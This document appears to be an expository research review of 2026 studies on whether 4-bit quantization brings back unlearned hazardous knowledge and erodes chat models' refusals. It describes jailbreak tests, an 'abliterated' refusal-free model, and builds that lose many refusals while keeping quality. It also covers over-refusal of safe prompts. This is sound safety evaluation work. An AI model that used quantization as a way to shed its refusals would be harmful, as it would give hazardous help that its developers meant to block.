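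### Evidence against a simple return

When someone rounds a 16-bit model to 4 bits, small updates survive on average, so they should not vanish completely.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports a case where quantization did not bring the knowledge back. It used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. On the biology questions, the unlearning method NPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 0.763 to 0.443. The typical weight changes in the paper's baseline methods were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap in the NF4 format. Yet after NF4 rounding, the NPO model scored 0.423, still far below the original. It also scored 0.563 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.603 originally, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the low biology score.

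Recovery also varies on MUSE itself. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with the same six methods. GA with a KL penalty scored 0.00 for reciting the novels at both 16 and 4 bits. With the same penalty, NPO's score fell from 51.39 at 16 bits to 38.65 at 4 bits, although it had forgotten less before quantization. Different training settings may have produced larger updates, which would fit the first explanation, or flatter minima, which would fit the second.

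Experiments with larger updates are not decisive either. Zhang and colleagues made forgetting survive quantization by raising the learning rate tenfold, but high learning rates can also lead training to flatter minima. Sadhu and colleagues set a minimum size for weight changes in chosen layers. After rounding, accuracy on the forgotten questions rose by 0.028 when they chose the layers least involved in the answers and fell by 0.024 when they chose layers at random. This suggests that size alone isn't enough, though differences this small could be noise.

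The random-noise test would separate the explanations best, and Wang and colleagues come closest to running it. They shifted an unlearned model's weights along two random directions and found that loss changed much more sharply on forgotten material than on retained material. But they did not match the size of these shifts to the rounding error or check whether the model recited the articles again. Kaya's evidence on rounding errors is about refusals rather than unlearned knowledge.

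An even cleaner test would add the original model's rounding error to the unlearned weights, which disturbs the model about as much as quantization does but leaves the unlearning update intact. If the knowledge still returned, forgetting would be fragile in the way Wang and colleagues describe, but if it did not, the loss of the update would explain why quantization brings it back. For now, the return of retained knowledge makes a lost update the better explanation for the MUSE results, though the WMDP results show that a tiny update can survive quantization.

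### Larger changes in fewer places

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, uses the higher learning rate but trains only part of the network. It first measures how strongly each part affects the forgetting loss, then trains the top 1% to 10%.

On the Harry Potter task with GA and a KL penalty, SURE cut the 4-bit recitation score from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the retrained model's 13.6, but retained knowledge also fell from 51.3 to 35.5. For NPO with retain training, recitation fell from 66.0 to 0.0 and retained knowledge from 53.2 to 43.2. The damage can extend beyond retained knowledge. With GA and retain training, a truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before quantization. SURE worked better against recitation than against knowledge of the plot. With NPO and a KL penalty, the 4-bit score on questions about the novels rose from 34.2 to 36.9.

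Sadhu and colleagues choose the location by tracing which parts of the model produce the answers. Their method, MANSU, has three steps:

1. Find the MLP layers that contribute most to correct answers on the forget set.
2. Train only those layers, skipping the weights that matter most for retained abilities.
3. Enlarge any weight change smaller than a set minimum, based on the gaps in the 4-bit format.

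On the biology questions, MANSU lowered Llama's accuracy from 0.763 to 0.430, and to 0.390 after quantization, while its MMLU score fell only from 0.603 to 0.573. That is a modest improvement on plain NPO, which gave a biology accuracy of 0.423 after quantization and an MMLU score of 0.563. MANSU caused much less forgetting in Qwen-3-8B, where biology accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.617, and to 0.581 after quantization.

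The third step's contribution is hard to judge. Without it, accuracy still fell slightly after rounding, by 0.008, so the small changes survived in that run too. Adding the step raised MMLU from 0.471 to 0.573, which is odd for a step that makes changes larger. One passage in the paper instead describes the step as resetting small changes to zero, which could explain the better MMLU score.

### Concentrating the change with LoRA

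Abitante and colleagues train low-rank adapters for unlearning and merge them into the model before rounding. They expect these adapters to tolerate learning rates of 0.0001 or more, which would make the changes large enough to survive rounding. The learning rate probably matters more than the low-rank form, since Sandha and colleagues' small adapter lost most of its update when merged.

The best results came from GA with a KL penalty on the Harry Potter task. At 4 bits, LoRA scored 0.00 on questions about the novels and 50.30 on retained knowledge, compared with 23.64 and 44.13 for full fine-tuning. With NPO and retain training, LoRA raised 4-bit retained knowledge from 50.17 to 58.10 and cut recitation from 41.18 to 20.30. But the score for knowledge of the novels also rose, from 25.64 to 36.64, so LoRA was worse at removing that knowledge.

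LoRA made little difference on the news articles. With GA and a KL penalty, the 4-bit recitation score was 41.72, compared with 46.35 for the original model at 4 bits, because the model had barely forgotten the articles at full precision. The fully fine-tuned models in this study didn't regain their knowledge after rounding either, so the results don't show that LoRA prevents recovery, only that it can give a better balance between forgetting and retained ability at 4 bits.

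### Rounding noise during unlearning

Wang and colleagues select about 0.1% of the weights, choosing those where the forgetting loss curves sharply but the retain loss does not. They round the matrix rows containing these weights when computing the forgetting loss, so that training moves towards a flatter region. They also update only the layers that matter most for forgetting.

The table compares 4-bit models on the news articles, starting from GA with a KL penalty.

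| 4-bit model | Recitation | Forgotten facts | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| GA + KL penalty | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| With SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| With rounding noise and selected layers | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

With either remedy, the model forgets nearly as well as the retrained model, but it also loses knowledge it was meant to keep. Wang and colleagues' method loses less of that knowledge. It also reduced how much forgotten knowledge came back after quantization with AWQ and GPTQ.

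The "noise" is the rounding itself, applied with the same rule for choosing the scale as the later quantizer. The loss therefore reflects which changes survive rounding, as in quantization-aware training. This would help under either explanation, so the method's success doesn't confirm the sharp-minimum explanation.

### Stopping at a margin

Two other methods act on logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. One, by Mishra and Mehreen, penalizes the unlearned model until its logits on the forget set differ from the original's by at least 0.5. They argue that this forces the weights across rounding boundaries, but many weight changes too small to cross a boundary can add up to a large change in a logit. On the news articles, the 4-bit models trained with this penalty had recitation scores between 24 and 37. The 4-bit original scored 36, and GA with retain training scored 24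 without the penalty.

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, compare each forgotten token with its strongest rivals instead. In its simplest form, their margin is

m = z_y − log Σ exp(z_v)

where z_y is the logit of the forgotten token and the sum covers the k most likely alternatives. Their method, MASC, lowers m wherever the forgotten token is still too dominant. Training stops once few enough tokens in a small sample exceed the limit.

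MASC was designed for speed, but it also held up well under 4-bit quantization. Its recitation score for the novels was 0.90 before quantization and 0.87 after. For SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the same score rose from 0.00 to 71.27. On the news articles, MASC's recitation score rose from 1.10 to 5.79, and its score on facts the model was trained to forget rose from 19.37 to 28.80.

How much MASC damages knowledge the model should keep depends on the task. At full precision, MASC kept 65.30 of the original model's 69.13 points for retained knowledge on the Harry Potter task, but only 23.14 of 54.90 on the news articles. Di Gennaro and colleagues give no retained-knowledge scores after rounding. They also trained MASC with LoRA adapters and compared it with full fine-tuning only at full precision, so its resistance to rounding could come from the margin, the adapters or both.

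## Do quantized chat models still refuse what the originals refused?

Refusals come from fine-tuning, so quantization could undo them, as it sometimes undoes unlearning. Many 4-bit builds refuse about as often as the originals, but some refuse far less, and the usual quality scores don't show which ones.

In 2024, Hong and colleagues tested eight aspects of trustworthiness in compressed models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports that Hong's team found moderate quantization mostly harmless. Later audits covered more builds, and their results were less uniform.

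### No method is safest throughout

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 quantized variants of four chat models on four safety benchmarks. They quantized the models with four post-training methods and two that involve further training. One benchmark was their own set of 1,067 challenging questions, for which people judged 4,268 answers.

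No quantization method was safest across all models, bit widths and benchmarks. At 4 bits, QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unrounded, worked best for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but did poorly on Mistral-7B-Instruct. AWQ did well on Mistral but reduced safety more on Llama. Safety losses were generally larger at 2 bits.

QLoRA and training with the straight-through estimator produced less safe models than the methods that involve no training. The extra training, rather than the rounding, may explain the difference, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals without any rounding.

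The results also depended on the kind of test. On a multiple-choice safety benchmark, the 4-bit models scored higher on average than the 16-bit originals. Llama's score on the same benchmark was indistinguishable from that of an "abliterated" copy, which had been modified to remove its refusals. A model can pick the safe answer from a list and still write an unsafe one, so multiple-choice scores are weak evidence about refusal.

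### Good text and fewer refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether a developer can skip safety tests when a quantized model still writes well. The study covers 51 model-format combinations, drawn from six models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Each combination answered the same 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts, the latter including harmful requests and jailbreaks. The main quality score, BERTScore, uses another language model to compare the meaning of an answer with that of a reference text.

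Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while its quality score either rose or fell by at most 2 points. Nine builds met this definition, with refusal rates dropping by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose BERTScore rose by 8.5 points.

The table groups the quantized builds by format. The number in a GGUF name such as Q4_K_M gives the approximate bits per weight, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds all use 4 bits. The last column shows the largest change in refusal rate, in percentage points, according to a language model that judged the answers.

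| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Largest change in judged refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden dangers, meaning that they lost safety in a way a quality check would have missed. Both builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost quality as well as safety, so a quality check would have caught them. None of the Q4_K_M builds was a hidden danger, although they use roughly as many bits per weight as AWQ and GPTQ.

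The falls of 12 to 68 points are in "direct refusal", a separate measure that apparently looks for typical refusal phrases. The judge's labels also show very large losses, so the problem is not just an artifact of phrase matching. But at least one of the nine builds is doubtful. Llama-3.2-1B in Q3_K_S qualified because direct refusal fell by 13.64 points, while the judge's labels show no change above 8.18 points in any Q3_K_S build. Kadadekar also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and the relabelling changed none of the hidden-danger classifications.

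The contrast between formats may partly reflect the software. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds with other libraries. The baselines appear to be GGUF files, since the study describes seven GGUF levels but includes only six among the quantized formats. If so, the AWQ and GPTQ comparisons changed both the weights and the software, which may format prompts differently. Such a difference could explain the surprising 8-point gain in quality after rounding to 4 bits. Running the 16-bit models in the libraries used for AWQ and GPTQ would show how much of the loss comes from rounding.

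### Quality scores as a substitute for safety tests

Even with that uncertainty, testing safety only when quality looks poor is risky, because a developer who did this would probably have approved all nine hidden dangers.

Kadadekar also compared quality measures with safety measures across the builds of each model. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation in at least one model and a negative one in another. This does not prove that the relationship really reverses between models. If quality and safety were unrelated, the sign in each model would be random, and the chance that all six models agreed would be only

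2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%

Nearly every pairing would then be mixed anyway. Under either reading, a developer cannot infer the refusal rate from a quality score.

Perplexity is a poor guide to how many refusals a model loses when it is quantized. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) kept the weights at 16 bits and quantized the key-value cache, which stores results already computed for earlier tokens. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, but the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Llama-3.1 lost only 1.7% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache, even though its perplexity rose to 31.0.

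Refusal tests similarly cannot rule out other faults. In Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, a quantized model that still refused harmful requests included unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of its answers to open-ended questions.

### A screen based on how refusals begin

The builds that lost the most refusals also tended to phrase their remaining refusals differently. The originals often opened with the same few words, while the damaged builds used more varied openings and wrote longer refusals. Kadadekar turned this into a screening score, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), based on how four quantities change after quantization:

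- the share of refusals that use the most common opening
- the number of distinct openings relative to the number of refusals
- the entropy of the openings, which measures how evenly the refusals spread over them
- the average length of a refusal

The score is

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

where each φ is the size of one change, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the study, and each weight w reflects how strongly that change correlated with lost refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Its score was 0.43. Any build that scores at least 0.10 goes on to full safety testing.

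The screen flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and it placed 23 of the 45 quantized builds in the low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the four quantities, the weights and the cutoff using those same 45 builds. As a partial check, Kadadekar left out one build at a time and recalculated the weights and scaling from the other 44. The result held, but the check kept the same four quantities and cutoff, and the data usually still included other builds of the same model, so it gives little idea of how the screen would perform on a new model family.

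Kadadekar looked for outside data to test the formula on but found no public collection of full refusals from several quantized copies of one model. A simpler screen that used only the number of distinct openings caught nine of the ten cases, so the full formula's advantage comes from a single build. The savings are also modest, because a developer still has to run harmful prompts through every build to collect its refusals.

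### Internal signs of lost refusals

Testing a model's internal activity might avoid having to generate and judge answers. Kadadekar tried four such tests on 17 model versions, covering 16-bit, AWQ and GPTQ. None could separate the dangerous versions from the others.

Two tests, one of uncertainty about the first token of the answer and one of the model's confidence more generally, showed no useful difference. A third test compared the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's activity that earlier research had linked to refusing. Its cosine similarity with the original was above 0.97 in every quantized build, including those that had lost most of their refusals, so the direction can apparently stay almost the same while the behaviour changes.

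In the fourth test, rounding errors were 1.39 times larger in the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts than in other neurons. This suggests how quantization could affect safety, but the errors were just as uneven in versions that still refused. With only 17 versions, the tests could have missed a weak relationship, though one that weak would not make a reliable screen.

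### Quantization combined with random sampling

Operators often change the sampling temperature as well as the weights. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it chooses less probable ones more often. A model that is close to the boundary between refusing and complying might switch between them more easily when both the weights and the temperature change.

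In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models in 16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ versions, at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They covered 161 of the 162 combinations and collected about 322,000 answers, which a panel of six models judged.

The 4-bit versions were as safe as the originals or safer in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which was already the least safe. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

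Quantization and higher temperature generally did not amplify each other's effect on attack success. If each alone raised attack success by 5 points, amplification would mean that both together raised it by more than 10. Prasad and Pal's index of amplification ranged from −0.195 to 0.045, and the combined effect was mostly smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

Higher temperature mainly made the models less consistent. In vulnerable models, the flip rate for safety decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even when the average attack success rate changed little. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found the same tendency when varying only the temperature and the random seed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. An evaluator who samples one answer per prompt can therefore get the average roughly right and still miss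 requests that the model would answer on a second attempt.

Prasad and Pal's results for AWQ are hard to reconcile with those of Kadadekar, who classified three of the five AWQ builds as hidden dangers. The two audits used different prompts, judges and measures. Prasad and Pal counted successful attacks, while Kadadekar counted missing refusals, which can include harmless answers.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a third study of 4-bit models, does little to settle this. Among its six small models, the refusal rate rose by 10 percentage points in two, fell by 10 in one and stayed the same in three. But every rate is a multiple of 10%, so the test may have used as few as ten prompts. The paper also says quantization disabled the safeguards of Phi-3.5-mini, but that model refused only 20% of harmful requests before quantization and 30% after.

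### What counts as a refusal

Abbas and colleagues studied how the method of counting affects the result. Suppose that a model truly refuses a share π of requests. If a detector recognizes a share s of those refusals and wrongly flags a share f of the other answers, the measured refusal rate is

m = sπ + f(1 − π)

Suppose a detector catches a share s of refusals and wrongly flags a share f of other answers. If quantization changes neither s nor f, a detector that does better than chance may understate a real change in the refusal rate, but it cannot create a false one. If quantization changes how the model phrases its refusals, however, s can change, and the measured rate can change with it. For example, suppose the model refuses 80% of requests both before and after quantization, and the detector never flags other answers. If the new phrasing cuts s from 0.9 to 0.6, the measured rate drops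 from 72% to 48%, although the model refuses as often as before.

Detectors used in research have missed refusals because of how they were written. Abbas and colleagues first tried a detector that searched the first 200 characters of an answer for 30 phrases. It missed refusals with curly apostrophes, which one model family used, and refusals that followed a long preamble. On 90 hand-labelled answers, deliberately chosen to include many of these difficult cases, it found a third of the refusals, while a corrected version found 80%.

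They then compared eight chat models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, before and after 4-bit NF4 rounding. On 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, the corrected detector recorded an average fall in refusal of 4.7 points. They used the human labels to estimate what replaced those refusals:

| Part of the measured fall | Points |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 2.6 |
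| Answers that neither refused nor caused harm | 1.0 |
| Refusals that the detector missed | 1.1 |

The rise in harmful answers was therefore little more than half of the measured fall in refusals. These figures rest on few labels and on the assumption that, within each group of similar answers, the detector's errors did not change with numerical precision. The labels cannot rule out a shift of 2.6 points, which could erase the estimated rise. The direction of the change is better supported than its size, because a separate classifier, WildGuard, also found a rise in harmful answers after rounding, of 3.9 points.

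The same problem could affect the models Kadadekar labels hidden dangers. Their refusals became longer and more varied, the kind of change that makes phrase matching fail. In one Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, the phrase-based refusal rate and the judge's rate differed by 65 percentage points.

Individual answers are even less reliable than refusal rates. Abbas and colleagues gave SmolLM2-1.7B the same 520 requests in two different orders, eight at a time. Changing the order changed one label at 16 bits and 35 at 8 bits, because this 8-bit method also rounds activations, which makes answers sensitive to tiny differences in how the software groups the prompts. In both orders, though, the 8-bit model refused 9 to 10 percentage points more often than the original. At 4 bits, the same model refused 18.5 percentage points less often than the original.

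### Calibration text and test prompts

Audits often don't report the calibration text used for AWQ and GPTQ. FriendliAI's *Quantization Details*, a model card that appears to describe one of Kadadekar's builds, lists 128 calibration samples from WikiText. WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles and contains hardly any requests that a chat model would refuse.

This could help explain Kadadekar's large losses, but nobody has tested it on those builds. Calibration cannot be the only cause of lost refusals, because some of Abbas and colleagues' models lost them under NF4 rounding, which uses no calibration text. *Q-resafe* varies the calibration dataset from benign to directly harmful text, treating the dataset as a risk in its own right.

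The test prompts also limit what an audit can detect. AdvBench consists of short, direct requests, and many chat models refuse nearly all of them. The 16-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8%, so its refusal rate had almost no room to rise. A build could also become easier to persuade and still refuse these easy requests. Jailbreaks leave more room for refusal rates to rise or fall. Kaya found that a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate on jailbreaks was 10.3 points lower than the original's, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Most audits use only English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also covers Korean and Arabic, and reports that safety losses were especially pronounced outside English.

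### Fewer refusals of harmless requests

A fall in refusals can mean that the model has become less cautious about everything. Some of that change may be welcome, since chat models also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. An audit has to test both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous to show which kind the model has stopped refusing.

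Abbas and colleagues measured over-refusal with 250 safe prompts from the XSTest benchmark. On average, the models refused 18.6% of them before 4-bit rounding and 19.1% after. Individual models had large changes in opposite directions, which mostly cancelled out in the average. The table gives the change in percentage points for the four models whose over-refusal changed significantly.

| Model | Change in refusal of harmful requests | Change in refusal of safe requests |
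|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | −9.8 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.0 | +22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | −15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | +5.2 |

Only SmolLM2-360M became more willing to answer in general. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved on this test, answering many more safe requests while still refusing nearly all the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B became much less useful without a clear gain in safety, and testing only harmful requests would not have revealed the loss. SmolLM2-1.7B lost the most refusals of harmful requests but showed no significant change on safe ones, so it became worse at distinguishing the two.

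Kadadekar's safety tests do not include safe prompts of this kind. Some of the builds that lost refusals may therefore also have stopped refusing harmless requests, though this would not make a 68-point loss acceptable.

### Do larger models behave the same way?

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 8 billion weights. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models with 13 or 70 billion weights, or to the most advanced systems, without repeating the tests.

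Even among small models, size does not reliably predict how much refusal falls after quantization. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2, direct refusal fell by 62 to 68 points in the 1-billion-weight model but only 21 to 23 in the 3-billion-weight model. Under NF4, the larger SmolLM2 models lost more, with falls of 4.0 points at 135 million weights, 9.8 at 360 million and 18.5 at 1.7 billion. The smallest models may have lost less because they refused less often before quantization.

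Xu and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion weights, though they rounded the key-value cache and left the weights alone. They measured the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance:

| Model | Cache precision | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 bits | 90.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 bits | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8% |
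| Qwen2.5-72B | 2 bits | 98.4% |

Larger models in the same family tolerated coarser rounding. Qwen2.5-7B began to fail at 6 bits, while the 72-billion-weight version did not collapse until 2 bits. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, remained safe at 4 bits, but Mistral-7B did not. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Gemma-2-9B also did not fail until 2 bits.

Some of these failures would be obvious in use. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B complied with more than half of the unsafe XSTest requests it had previously refused, but it also refused 85.2% of the safe ones, up from 2.0%. It had largely lost the ability to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. In a milder and more realistic case, Qwen2.5-7B was run with an FP8 cache in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and lost 7.1% or 30.3% of its refusals,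 depending on which of two FP8 formats the cache used.

Cache rounding adds errors to the information a model carries from one token to the next, whereas weight rounding changes the model itself, so a model may tolerate one and not the other. The experiments show that a large model can lose its refusals when rounding is coarse enough, but not how a 70-billion-weight model with 4-bit weights would behave. Small-model audits are a good reason to test such a model directly, but they can't predict how many refusals it would lose.

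## Why do two 4-bit copies of the same model behave differently?

Audits of 4-bit chat models have reached different conclusions about whether quantization weakens refusals, and two builds of one model can behave differently even with the same number of bits per weight. Perhaps refusals are so sensitive that any error as large as 4-bit rounding changes them, in a direction that depends on the model. Or perhaps the effect depends on the pattern of the rounding errors, so that two equally large errors can make the same model refuse more in one build and less in another.

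In November 2026, Kaya compared how real rounding errors and artificial ones of the same size affected a model's refusals. Masud and Shefa ran a similar experiment that month, but measured a model's favourite animal. In both studies, the size of the error could not explain the change in behaviour.

### Answers that change at 8 bits

Kaya first checked how much the answers of three chat models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) change when quantization has no overall effect. The models always chose the most probable next token. Rerunning the 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B gave identical text.

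The 8-bit builds predicted reference text about as well as the originals, but only 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies matched the originals word for word. The judge, another language model, changed its label for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points in any model. Kaya attributes this to many replies starting close to the boundary between refusing and complying, where a tiny disturbance changes an early token and the rest of the reply can then either refuse or comply.

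At 4 bits, the labels changed for 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0% of prompts. Random sampling alone has a similar effect. Two sampled runs of the 16-bit model disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama.

Other steps in releasing a model also change individual answers. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares copies of models that choose among listed options in one pass, using 307,900 decisions. Quantizing to 8 bits changed 0.81% to 1.08% of the top choices but changed accuracy by at most 0.018 percentage points. The earlier merging step changed 0.45% to 0.68% of the top choices. For the largest model, switching software changed as many choices as going from 16 to 8 bits.

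A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that quantization had a particular effect. Kaya instead checks whether more labels change in one direction than the other. If n labels change and each is equally likely to change in either direction, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √n. In one test of 4-bit Llama, 67 of 400 labels changed, 54 towards not complying and 13 towards complying. The difference of 41 is about five times the standard deviation (√67 ≈ 8.2), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Dividing 41 by 400 gives the 10.3-point fall in compliance.

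An 8-bit copy is usually a good baseline for this kind of comparison. Abbas and colleagues found no significant change in how often models refused safe prompts after 8-bit quantization, and the largest change was 3.6 points. But one of their 8-bit models refused harmful requests noticeably more often, so 8-bit quantization doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour.

### Opposite shifts at 4 bits

Kaya tested the models in two settings. In the forced start, the model continues a compliant reply whose opening is already written. In the free start, the model receives a jailbreak and begins the reply itself. The table shows the change in compliance, in percentage points, from the original models to the standard 4-bit builds, which were made with round-to-nearest in groups of 64 weights.

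| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only Qwen2.5-3B's +6.2 and Llama's −10.3 are statistically significant. Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 10.0 points on an initial set of 200 jailbreaks but by only 3.8 on 400 new ones, so results from small tests can be unreliable.

The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which build wrote each reply, and found a shift of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Kaya stopped each reply after 128 tokens, which often cut Qwen2.5-3B off just as it began to comply. The judge usually counted a reply as harmful only if the harmful content was in the text, while Kaya counted a reply that had clearly begun to deliver it. Both sets of labels and a separate safety classifier show an increase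 in harmful replies.

Llama's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, but its refusals of harmless requests written like jailbreaks also rose, from 9.5% to 15.2%. It refused plainly worded safe requests about as often as before, so the fall in compliance does not mean that it got better at recognizing harm. The fall also disappeared when Kaya supplied a generic agreeable opening to the same jailbreaks. The same build can therefore look changed in one test but not in another.

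A general loss of ability doesn't explain the shifts either. Of the three models, Llama lost the least predictive accuracy at 4 bits but had the largest significant shift by the judge's labels. The MXFP4 format hurt prediction most in every model, yet it changed Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour by only −0.7 points.

### Rearranging the rounding error

To separate size from pattern, Kaya worked with the rounding error itself. For each weight matrix W, let E be this error. Adding E to W in 16 bits should reproduce the 4-bit build, and it did. Kaya then made other 16-bit models with altered errors:

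- The mirrored error, −E, has the same sizes in the same places, with every sign reversed.
- The shuffled errors keep the same values within each group of 64 weights but assign them to different weights.
- The Gaussian errors are random noise, scaled so that each row of the matrix moves as far as it did under rounding.

If refusal depended only on the amount of disturbance, all of these would shift a model in the same direction as the real error. The table shows the changes in compliance, in percentage points, for the two models with a significant shift.

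| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real, E | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored, −E | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The six shuffled and Gaussian errors produced average shifts of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, both close to zero. Reversing the real error also reversed the estimated shift, though neither reversed result is significant alone. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

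The mirrored error allows a rough split of each shift. Half the difference between the real 4-bit build and the mirrored copy is the part that reverses with the error's sign, and half their sum is the part that doesn't. For Llama,

(−10.3 − 3.7)/2 = −7.0 and (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3

so about a third of the fall might have happened with either sign. For Qwen2.5-3B, the parts are 4.6 and 1.6.

The case is weaker for Llama than for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama's three versions with shuffled errors shifted by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, while its three with Gaussian errors shifted by an average of +2.5. Shuffling keeps large errors in the groups that had them, whereas Gaussian noise spreads evenly along each row. The location of the large errors may therefore matter as well as their signs, but three versions of each kind are too few to tell.

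Random errors could do harm too. One Gaussian error raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points, and the average effect was near zero because some errors raised compliance while others lowered it. The experiment gives no reason to expect rounding to make models less safe in general.

Other quantization methods produced different patterns of error, and different behaviour:

| 4-bit build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
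|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | build failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Q4_K_M did not change either rate significantly, although it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the individual labels. Its extra bits do not explain the stable rates, at least for Qwen2.5-3B, because a round-to-nearest build with groups of 32 weights also used 5.0 bits per weight and raised harmful continuations by 4.1 points.

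Two 4-bit copies can have very different quantization errors and still shift the model's behaviour in the same direction. For Llama, the MXFP4 and round-to-nearest errors had a typical cosine similarity of 0.07, but MXFP4 lowered compliance with jailbreaks by 16.0 points and round-to-nearest lowered it by 10.3. This is possible because a behaviour depends on only some of the directions in which the weights can move, and two nearly unrelated errors can both have a component along those directions.

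### Why predictive accuracy misses the shift

Kaya also added half and twice the real error. The likelihood columns show how much worse each model became at predicting the original model's replies to harmless prompts, in nats (a unit of information) per token. The other columns show percentage-point changes in compliance.

| Error added | Qwen2.5-3B, compliance | Qwen2.5-3B, likelihood lost | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance | Llama-3.2-3B, likelihood lost |
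|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Real | +4.8 | 0.144 | −10.7 | 0.038 |
| Double | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

Halving Llama's quantization error roughly halved its change in behaviour but cut its loss of likelihood to about an eighth. A likelihood check would probably miss a loss of 0.005, even though the model's rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

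A standard approximation for small changes explains the difference. If the added error is aE, then

change in behaviour ≈ a(g·E)

change in loss ≈ ½a²(EᵀHE)

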